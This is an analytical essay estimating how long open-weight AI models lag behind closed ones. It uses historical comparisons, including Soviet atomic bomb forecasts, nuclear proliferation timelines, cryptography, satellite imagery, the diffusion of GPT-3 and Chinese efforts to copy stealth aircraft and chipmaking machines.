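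Physicists such as Bethe reasoned similarly. They had met leading Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. Bethe and Seitz considered what any country would need to build a bomb, including a motive, talent, technology and uranium, and estimated that it would take five years.

Groves thought the physics was the easy part. He had directed the construction of the factories and doubted that Soviet industry could build anything similar. In September 1945 he estimated three years for the science and five for the industrial work, or up to ten at a peacetime pace. In October he said 5 to 20 years, depending on the effort, and in November 15 to 20. Another reason for his doubt, which he could not give in public, was that an organisation under his control had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

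His view of Soviet industry came partly from American businessmen. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a call in May 1945 to an official at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium factory at Hanford. The official had seen Soviet workers ruin the machinery at an ammonia plant in Moscow and did not expect the Soviets to "live long enough" to copy Hanford. On 1 June, other executives gave a government committee more careful estimates. DuPont's president said a plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years, even with the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought they could have an electromagnetic uranium plant fully running in three years or more with German help. The vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium by pushing it as a gas through very fine barriers. The committee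 concluded the American lead in production was three to ten years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

These estimates were better than the one Groves settled on. The United States had built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it required only a plant like Hanford, and the industrialists' estimate of four or five years for Hanford was close to correct. Groves kept counting every kind of plant. In a 1948 magazine article, he wrote that the Soviet Union would need more than a decade even with complete blueprints, and pointed out that the diffusion plant alone had required 12,000 drawings. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way one did.

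In September 1945 Robert Patterson told President Truman, in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, that the best-qualified experts expected a Soviet bomb in 4 to 20 years. Patterson stressed the top of that range, writing that the American monopoly would almost certainly end within 20 years. The Soviet Union took about 4 years, the bottom of the range. A range this wide could support nearly any policy, from immediate negotiations to a long period of American dominance.

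### How the CIA reached 1953

In October 1946, the CIA first estimated that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Later revisions moved towards the end of that range. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury remarks that the forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise.

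The analysts had almost no direct information, because Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on atomic energy and the secret police ran the bomb factories. So the CIA turned to the supply of uranium ore, which it believed it could measure. Prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and Western export controls were meant to keep out the equipment for processing it.

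Evidence against this came from an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use on this scale except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they set this aside because they estimated that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply the reactors.

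The analysts also worked out a worst case from the American timetable. The United States had started its first small reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. If the Soviet Union had reached the same stage by June 1947, its first bomb could come in January 1950 at the earliest. In fact, the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The American timetable was an excellent guide to the interval, but the analysts assumed a starting date six months too late. They made a larger error in the most probable date, which they put more than three years after the worst case because they expected a uranium shortage to slow the work.

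On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA again circulated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Burr adds in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts repeated the date in September, three days before Truman announced that the test had taken place.

### Why most forecasts were too long

Groves and the CIA were right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles. Gordin writes that these slowed the Soviet project more than anything else. But the forecasters did not account for how far Stalin would go to overcome them. He could send prospectors across Central Asia, seize factories in Eastern Europe and deprive the civilian economy of resources. Steury lists other advantages that the American timetable did not allow for, including captured German scientists, published American reports and the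 certainty that a bomb could work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies also helped by supplying a plutonium bomb design that needed no enriched uranium.

People who knew more secrets tended to predict a longer lag. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". The secrets were mostly about how hard the work had been for the Americans, with little about what the Soviet Union was doing. Staff at a leading AI company are in a similar position because they know in detail what it took to build their own model but much less about their competitors.

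Some forecasts were also more accurate than their reasoning justified. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) names the Air Force as the only institution that got the date right, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the mid- to late 1950s. Gordin suspects self-interest, because the Air Force would carry America's nuclear bombs and gained from an early Soviet threat, whereas the Navy gained from a late one. The Air Force's later prediction of several hundred Soviet missiles supports his suspicion, as it suggests that the Air Force tended to expect the worst and happened to be right about the bomb.

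Many of the forecasts were also vague. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept getting later. Forecasts of the open-weight lag can avoid these problems by naming a capability, a test and a date.

A crude outside view would have done better than most of these experts. The Americans had needed about three and a half years, so a forecaster who assumed that the Soviet Union would need the same from July 1945 would have predicted January 1949, seven months too early. The normalised lag, which is the follower's lag divided by the leader's development time, is 49/42, or about 1.2. But this rule is easy to pick in hindsight. In 1945 the only other case to learn from was the German project, which had failed.

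### Programmes that never produced a bomb

The second maker is by definition the fastest follower, and most of the others took far longer. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* lists 17 states that made a firm decision to build nuclear weapons, ten of which succeeded. Hymans counts the years from that decision to the first successful test, or to the first usable weapon if the state did not test.

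| State | Project began | Years to first bomb | Year of first bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1954 | 6 | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1955 | 9 | 1964 | 19 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | 1973 | 28 |
| India | 1964 | 10 | 1974 | 29 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | 1979 | 34 |
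| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | 1990 | 45 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | 2009 | 64 |

Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, tested its first nuclear weapon 87 months after the first American test. The lag was 175 months for France and 231 months for China. The last two columns of the table differ from the project lengths because most states started late. France needed only six years of work but did not begin until 1954. A forecast of the follower lag has to include both the time before a rival decides to compete and the time it then needs to do the work.

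The dates again depend on definitions. North Korea's first attempted test, in 2006, failed, so Hymans uses 2009. He includes India's 1974 explosion, although India described it as peaceful. He warns that all lists of this kind are unreliable because governments hide their nuclear work, but says other lists show the same trends.

The ten successful projects took a median of 7.5 years. That median is misleading as a forecast for a state just starting, because it leaves out the seven projects that had not produced a bomb. Libya gave up after 33 years, Yugoslavia after 13, Brazil after 12, Iraq after 9, South Korea after 8 and Syria after 6. Iran's project had run for 26 years and was still unresolved when Hymans drew up his list.

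Statisticians call such cases right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened. Brazil's 12 years do not reveal how long a Brazilian bomb would have taken, but they do show that it would have taken more than 12. Dropping these cases removes many of the slowest projects and makes the typical time look too short. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, keeps the partial information. It estimates the share S(t) of projects that would still have no bomb after t years:

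S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every year up to t in which a project succeeded

Here n is the number of projects that lasted at least until that year, and d is the number that succeeded in it. All 17 projects lasted until year 3, when one succeeded, so the share that had not yet succeeded was 16/17, or 94 percent. Abandoned projects count in n only until they stop. By year 10 the share had fallen to 56 percent. Five projects lasted until year 15, when Israel's succeeded, which reduced the share to 56 × 4/5, or about 44 percent. This was the first time it fell below half, so the median is 15 years, twice the figure for the successes alone.

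Even 15 years may be too short. The method assumes that the abandoned projects had the same prospects as those that carried on, but some governments probably stopped because their projects were going badly. If none of the six abandoned projects would ever have succeeded, the median for all 17 rises to 18 years. The exact numbers are unreliable with so few cases, but every reasonable way of counting the abandoned projects gives a longer time than leaving them out.

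Capability levels that open-weight models have not yet reached are censored in the same way, so an unbiased estimate of the open-weight lag has to include them.

### Why later programmes took longer

All seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, taking about 17 years on average. The later average leaves out the seven projects that had not produced a bomb, so it understates the slowdown.

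Most experts had expected the opposite. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would find the bomb easy to build. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that any determined industrial country could build one in less than three years, but no state on Hymans's list has done it that quickly.

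In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans attributes the difference between early and later bomb projects to how they were managed. He argues that a project needs thousands of specialists who can make technical decisions on technical grounds. Scientists usually get that freedom in countries where strong institutions limit what a ruler can interfere with. Where one man rules through personal loyalty, he tends to set impossible deadlines, promote flatterers and set teams against each other, and he interferes more the more he wants the bomb. Most of the early projects were in countries with strong institutions, and most of the later ones were in countries under personal rule.

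China tested a bomb after nine years, even though Mao Zedong's government was poor and highly politicised. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected his experts from political pressure and finished three years ahead of schedule. If he had only kept to the schedule, the Cultural Revolution would have begun before the project was finished, and its scientists would have been sent to work on farms. Iraq had more money, but it spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without producing any highly enriched uranium.

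Hymans considers other explanations and finds them weaker. A lack of money does not explain the pattern, because the states that failed had higher average incomes when they started than the states that succeeded. Inexperience does not explain it either, because most of the later projects began in countries that already had a research reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 fits the timing, but its inspections and export bans, including those on centrifuge parts, were feeble until the early 1990s, and the slowdown had begun well before then.

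The evidence that good management speeds up a project is suggestive rather than strong, because it comes from only a few projects and it is easy to call a project well managed once it has succeeded. A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) accepts that Hymans's book illustrates the importance of good management, but notes that Hymans has the far more ambitious aim of developing a general theory of how efficiently states build the bomb.

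The Soviet case is also awkward for Hymans. He counts it among the projects that respected their scientists, while Gordin attributes its speed to Stalin's use of terror. Both can be right about different parts of the work. Terror could produce mines, factories and labour, but Gordin says it could not speed up the physics, and the scientists doing that work may have had the freedom Hymans describes.

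On either account, the countries trying to build the bomb changed after 1970, but the bomb did not become harder to build. The leading open-weight developers have matched closed models several times, so they resemble the early nuclear projects more than the later ones. The median over all 17 states would overestimate their lag, though it may be a reasonable estimate for a government starting a frontier AI project from nothing.

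## How long capabilities took to reach the public: cryptography, satellite images and GPT-3

The public-availability lag can be many years longer than the follower lag, as it was for satellite imaging. In December 1976 the United States launched the first KH-11, a satellite that sent detailed pictures to the ground by radio instead of dropping canisters of film. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite of this type six years later. The public could not buy satellite images showing details one metre across until 1999.

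Forecasting the open-weight lag therefore requires estimating both how long other developers take to match the leader and how long they then wait before publishing.

### Matching the leader and publishing the result

Let Rᵢ be the time developer i needs to match the leader, and Pᵢ the further delay before it publishes its weights. The public gets the capability from whichever developer has the lowest total:

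open-weight lag = min over all i of (Rᵢ + Pᵢ)

The developers include the leader, whose R is zero. A developer that never publishes has an infinite P, so it can't determine the lag, however quickly it catches up.

Suppose a company releases a closed model and three invented developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, try to match it. All times are in months.

| Developer | R | P | R + P |
|---|---|---|---|
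| Ash | 2 | never publishes | – |
| Birch | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Cedar | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Ash sets the follower lag at two months, and Birch sets the open-weight lag at five months. If Birch keeps its model closed, the open-weight lag rises to 11 months, even though nobody has become slower at building models. If Cedar also keeps its model closed, the public never gets the capability from any of them.

As long as Birch keeps publishing, changes at the other two companies have little effect on the lag. It would still be five months if Ash matched the leader in a week or if Cedar sped up by three months. A trade restriction that delayed Cedar by a year would not lengthen it either.

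When many developers are near the frontier, at least one is likely to publish. If five developers can match the leader and each has a 30 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. With ten developers it is 97 percent. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, but a government could stop all the developers in its country from publishing at once. The developers' R values are also linked. Cedar may be learning from Birch's published models, in which case it would need more than nine months without them.

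### Secrets that outsiders rediscovered

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they didn't need to. Each person would have a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message, and a private key for decrypting it. Ellis had no practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, based on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In January 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described how two people could protect a message without first sharing a key, which led him to a way of agreeing on a key over an open line, but GCHQ kept all three men's work secret.

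Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method of key agreement in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT then found a cipher equivalent to Cocks's, and *Scientific American* described it to a general audience in August 1977. None of the five knew about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in December 1997. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had thought of a related scheme in 1974.

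GCHQ had an R of zero and a P of almost 28 years. Diffie had the idea in 1975, about five years after Ellis, but he and Hellman published it the next year, which made the public-availability lag just under seven years. In July 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), writing as a private citizen, warned their publisher, an engineering institute, that such work might break arms-export rules, but researchers went on publishing.

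Publication also seems to have sped up the step from idea to working cipher, since it let far more people work on the problem. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's cipher, while public researchers needed only nine months to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to the article in *Scientific American*.

Outsiders took much longer to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and comparing the results. Differences that turn up in the results more often than they would by chance reveal parts of the key. IBM researchers knew of the technique by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. The NSA knew of it too, and IBM kept it secret at the agency's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published it in August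 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had already known about it.

The government had published the whole of DES but not the reasons for its design. Biham and Shamir found that the cipher resisted their attack surprisingly well, while slightly altered versions were far weaker, which suggested that the designers had prepared for the attack. For more than a decade, outsiders could use and examine DES without learning the technique behind its design. Open-weight models have a similar limitation when their developers withhold the training data and methods.

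### Satellite images and the decision to release them

Companies could have built high-resolution satellites well before 1999 without having to rediscover how to photograph the Earth from space, but American companies needed the government's permission to sell the images. In March 1994 President Clinton issued a directive that opened the way for sales of high-resolution images, and the company Space Imaging launched its one-metre satellite, IKONOS, in September 1999. About 17 of the nearly 23 years between the first KH-11 and IKONOS passed before the directive, and licensing, building and launching took the remaining five and a half.

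Foreign competition helped to change the policy. A French company had sold images with ten-metre resolution since 1986, and Russia began selling two-metre images in 1992. American companies could argue that secrecy no longer kept such images from anyone with money and only lost them customers. A decision by one seller can therefore shorten P for others.

The lag depends on the starting date and the level of detail. American film satellites took pictures about this sharp in the 1960s, so counting from then makes the lag more than 30 years. The US government held back the sharpest images for longer, and did not let companies sell images with details much smaller than half a metre until 2014.

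| Capability | First success | Reached the public | Lag | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | rediscovery |
| Practical public-key cipher | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months | rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | August 1990 | about 16 years | rediscovery |
| One-metre satellite images | December 1976 | September 1999 | 22 years 9 months | change of policy |

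These lags range from under 4 years to almost 23, and even the shortest is several times the open-weight lag of 2026. The list probably leaves out the longest lags, because it can't include secret methods that no outsider has rediscovered and no agency has disclosed.

The table also uses "reached the public" loosely, to include technologies that most people could not yet easily use or afford. A programmer could use public-key encryption in 1977, but most people with a home computer had no convenient software for it until Philip Zimmermann released his free program PGP in 1991. Satellite images remained expensive until Google Earth made many of them free in 2005. Open-weight models go from available to easy to use faster, because other companies can offer a new model to their customers as soon as they have the weights.

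### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is a closer precedent. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report by Ben Cottier, examines how others caught up. In 2022 Cottier compared nine models and consulted about 30 experts.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, which made the follower lag seven months. DeepMind did not release the weights and described the model publicly only a year later. The first equally good model whose weights outsiders could obtain was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It barely qualifies as equally good, because Cottier allowed a difference in accuracy of up to 2 percent and OPT-175B was about 2 percent worse on average over 14 benchmarks.

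Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, perhaps hundreds or thousands of people. In November 2022, almost 30 months after GPT-3, Cottier was 90 percent confident that there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately. One appeared online in March 2023, when somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had also intended only for approved researchers. GPT-3's public-availability lag was therefore 23 months for approved researchers and about 33 months for everyone else. Both figures count from OpenAI's announcement, which Cottier estimates came about four months later than it could have.

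Building the model took little of the 23 months. Meta published OPT-175B about four months after training it, so R was roughly 19 months and P four. The project took only 78 days from its start to the trained model, but Meta did not start it until more than 16 months after GPT-3 appeared. France's bomb also came late because France started late.

Meta's late start made the work much cheaper. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90 percent confidence intervals for the costs.

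| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Engineers had also released free software for training a model on thousands of chips at once. In March 2022 DeepMind published a further improvement, training a smaller model on more text. Cottier calculates that this cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third.

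### What held the followers back

Compute was the largest obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimates that in an average project to build a similar model, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text. Expertise was the second largest obstacle, though a team could make up for some inexperience with money. A laboratory with $2 million for compute could not afford failed attempts, so only the best three to seven in the world could have replicated GPT-3 on that budget. With $10 million, a team of about four people with only two years' combined experience of training large models could have done it.

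Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, since OpenAI and others had published most of the important methods. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3, saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published settings. It lost about two months because no suitable training code was available. Even with free compute from a cloud company, the group's model was only about a ninth of GPT-3's size and was less capable.

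Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers to build a very large language model but were not convinced that it would be worth the expense. GPT-3 gave them evidence that it would be. If OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier research on the benefits of scale, Cottier thinks another developer would have discovered this about six months later, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 18 months.

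Developers publish datasets, training tools and smaller models, and each one makes the next closed model easier to copy. Cottier calls this accumulation a diffusion cascade. The cascade is a reason to expect R to rise for everyone if a leading developer stops publishing.

The study supports the view that compute was the main barrier to building a model like GPT-3, but the public lacked access because developers withheld the weights. Developers built nine such models before OPT-175B and did not make the weights of any of them widely available. If DeepMind, the fastest follower, had released Gopher's weights as soon as the model was trained, the public-availability lag would have been seven months instead of 23. More than two-thirds of the lag was therefore due to DeepMind not releasing the weights.

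Cottier was 70 percent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive on average. They did, and in 2023 OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4. But the open-weight lag later fell to a matter of months because other companies were willing to publish their models' weights. GPT-3 is only one case, and many of Cottier's estimates could be wrong by a large factor. He also considered the seven months DeepMind took unusually fast for such a large advance.

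### Why Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed other Chinese companies the benefits of publishing a model's weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that the attention from a release helps start-ups attract investors and staff. These start-ups also have too few advanced chips to serve all their users while training the next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips.

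Moonshot ran out of computing capacity in July 2026, so it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). It planned to publish the model's weights within ten days of the launch.

Other Chinese companies kept P similarly short that year. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised to release its weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for 12 days after its launch (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). These delays exclude any time the companies spent testing a finished model privately before launch. Even so, a P of two weeks is a small part of a lag of several months. Most of the lag in 2026 was R, whereas for GPT-3 the decision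 not to publish had mattered more.

Publishing a model also costs its developer revenue, because competitors can sell access to it without having paid for its development. Chinese developers are trying to recover some of that revenue through licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in 12 months to make a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3 services, according to 字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026), which cites Reuters. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a similar plan at Alibaba.

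These terms delay a large cloud company that obeys them, because it has to negotiate first, but they don't delay a criminal, who can download the weights on the first day. The payments could even keep the open-weight lag short if they make publishing profitable.

Alibaba went further in November and kept the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Only 15 weeks earlier, it had promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba had also offered an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, only as a service in 2025, so whether a company releases the weights of one model is weak evidence of whether it will release those of the next.

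Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed probably did not lengthen the open-weight lag. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days earlier, and in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored well below it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work (48.5 against 67.2). Qwen4-Max did well on other coding tests, but a closed model lengthens the lag only if it is clearly better than every model other developers publish. Losing Alibaba as a publisher does leave fewer alternatives if Moonshot also stops publishing its models.

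### American developers return to open weights

Meta moved in the opposite direction. After publishing its Llama models for years, it kept its new Muse Spark models closed. *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026) reports that by 10 August 2026 Meta was promising to release weights again. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, which *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) calls a reversal.

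Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the release as a way to give everyone access to advanced AI, including at home. The model runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Most households couldn't afford these, but a small business could, so a model near the open-weight frontier no longer always needs a data centre.

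Meta's best model is Muse Wonder, which it unveiled a few days before Muse Spark Open and kept closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a version of the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. He ranks it behind Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August. Meta's licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement, and it restricts what users may do with the model's outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the complicated terms.

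A company in Meta's position can publish its second-best model to win over developers while selling access to its best one. Muse Spark Open did not shorten the open-weight lag, because better Chinese models were already available. Like Cedar in the example, it instead reduces how far the lag would jump if the Chinese developers stopped publishing. Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models.

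Competition among publishers can also shorten P. Reflection and the French company Mistral had announced scores for new models that October, but Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either had released theirs. By September, several open-weight models were already just behind the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open.

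That spread protects the public's access if one company decides to stop publishing, but less so if a government changes its policy. The strongest publishers are all Chinese, and Webster notes that Beijing could stop them through legal or other means. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi called for openness in AI and also for security and control. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension rather than a promise to keep publishing. He thinks a ban would more likely follow cyberattacks on Chinese interests than political dissent, which the state already monitors closely.

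Companies may also add their own delays. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek policy from December 2026 requires a committee to approve any model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model in a risky field before the company publishes it. Models below that level face fewer checks. DeepSeek's P therefore depends partly on what its competitors have already published and is likely to be longest when DeepSeek would be the first to make a capability public.

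## Why some technologies are copied in months and others in decades

The time followers need to match a leader made up most of the open-weight lag in 2026, and it varies widely between technologies. Followers took seven months to match GPT-3 and four years to build an atomic bomb. They have needed decades for stealth aircraft, jet engines and the machines that print advanced chips. Whether AI belongs with the fast cases or the slow ones depends on why the slow ones took so long.

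### Stealth aircraft, jet engines and chipmaking machines

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar that air defences detect it late or not at all. The United States put the first one, the F-117, into service in 1983. In 2005 it added the F-22, a fighter that combined stealth with high speed and agility. China became the second country with a stealth aircraft in 2017, when it commissioned the J-20.

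The American programme began in 1974. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that its aim was to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft to a tenth. That distance depends only weakly on the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how much radar it reflects:

detection distance ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

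Designers had to make an aircraft's radar cross-section 10,000 times smaller to cut the distance at which radar could detect it to a tenth. If a follower made the cross-section 100 times smaller, radar could still detect its aircraft at about a third of the original distance.

The F-22's engines let it fly faster than sound without an afterburner, which adds thrust by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. Chinese engineers have struggled to match them. Gilli and Gilli report in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and that an engine intended for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015. The Chinese engines in an earlier copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 hours for the original's engines.

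The J-20 flew first with Russian engines and then with the Chinese WS-10, while work continued on the more powerful WS-15. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that the upgraded J-20As at an air show rehearsal on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s, and that it is unclear how many aircraft have the WS-15. A commentator quoted by Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, says the J-20's Chinese engines let it sustain supersonic cruise, but Newdick describes this as a capability the WS-15 is still meant to provide.

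Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest features, and chipmakers were using them for mass production by 2019. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), prints coarser features through a film of water. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines by July 2026, about two decades after ASML. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and adds that China's EUV prototype has made no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, whereas ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light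 source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that the Chinese source is three to five years from mass production.

| Technology | Leader | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft of any kind | F-117, 1983 | J-20, 2017 | 34 years |
| Advanced stealth fighter | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years, if the J-20 counts as a match |
| Engine for supersonic cruising | F-22, 2005 | WS-15, extent of service unclear in 2026 | possibly over 20 years |
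| Immersion DUV machine | ASML, mid-2000s | first production, 2026 | about 20 years |
| EUV machine | ASML, in mass production by 2019 | prototype, 2026 | over 7 years |

The EUV lag has not ended, so seven years is a minimum. The DUV lag, like the lag for the fusion bomb, depends on what counts as catching up. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV in the mid-2030s. News of production came a month later, but five machines a year is hardly commercial scale, so the forecast may still prove right. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), however, treats the news as an embarrassment for the forecast.

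Secrecy explains little of the delay in copying stealth aircraft. According to Westwick, the Soviet Union learned of the programme from American trade magazines by 1975, within a year of the first studies. Part of the theory was already Soviet, because the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published a way to calculate how objects scatter radar. The designers at Northrop, one of the two American companies involved, used a US Air Force translation of it. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a series by Gilli and Gilli, dates that publication to 1962 and adds that Russia and China examined an F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in the 1990s.

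### Gilli and Gilli's explanation

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, tried to explain why access to so much information helped so little. They argue that copying has an advantage over inventing only if the follower has the laboratories, factories and experience to use the leader's knowledge, and if that knowledge can be transferred. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

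A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, and n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 parts form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22. Tolerances have also shrunk, and three screws that stick out less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth.

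Complexity first raises the need for what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, the equipment and experience a follower must have before it can use what it learns. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, because making cars and aircraft engines required similar tools and skills. Modern weapons need tools that no civilian company has. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. General industrial strength is no substitute for this specialised capacity. Japan led the world in many areas of high technology in the 1980s and 1990s and had built weapons with the United States for decades, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

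Complexity also makes more of the necessary knowledge tacit, meaning that it is learned by doing and cannot be fully written down. An engineer with 30 years in manufacturing may recognise that one design will be easier to build than another without being able to say why. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the leading country struggled to reproduce its own technology. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material, it found few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 US Air Force study estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

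Much of this tacit knowledge belongs to organisations, because no individual has more than a fraction of it. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. Even Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated designer, thought the F-117 would never fly. He was right that its shape was unstable, but other engineers had spent over 20 years developing flight-control software that could correct for the instability many times a second.

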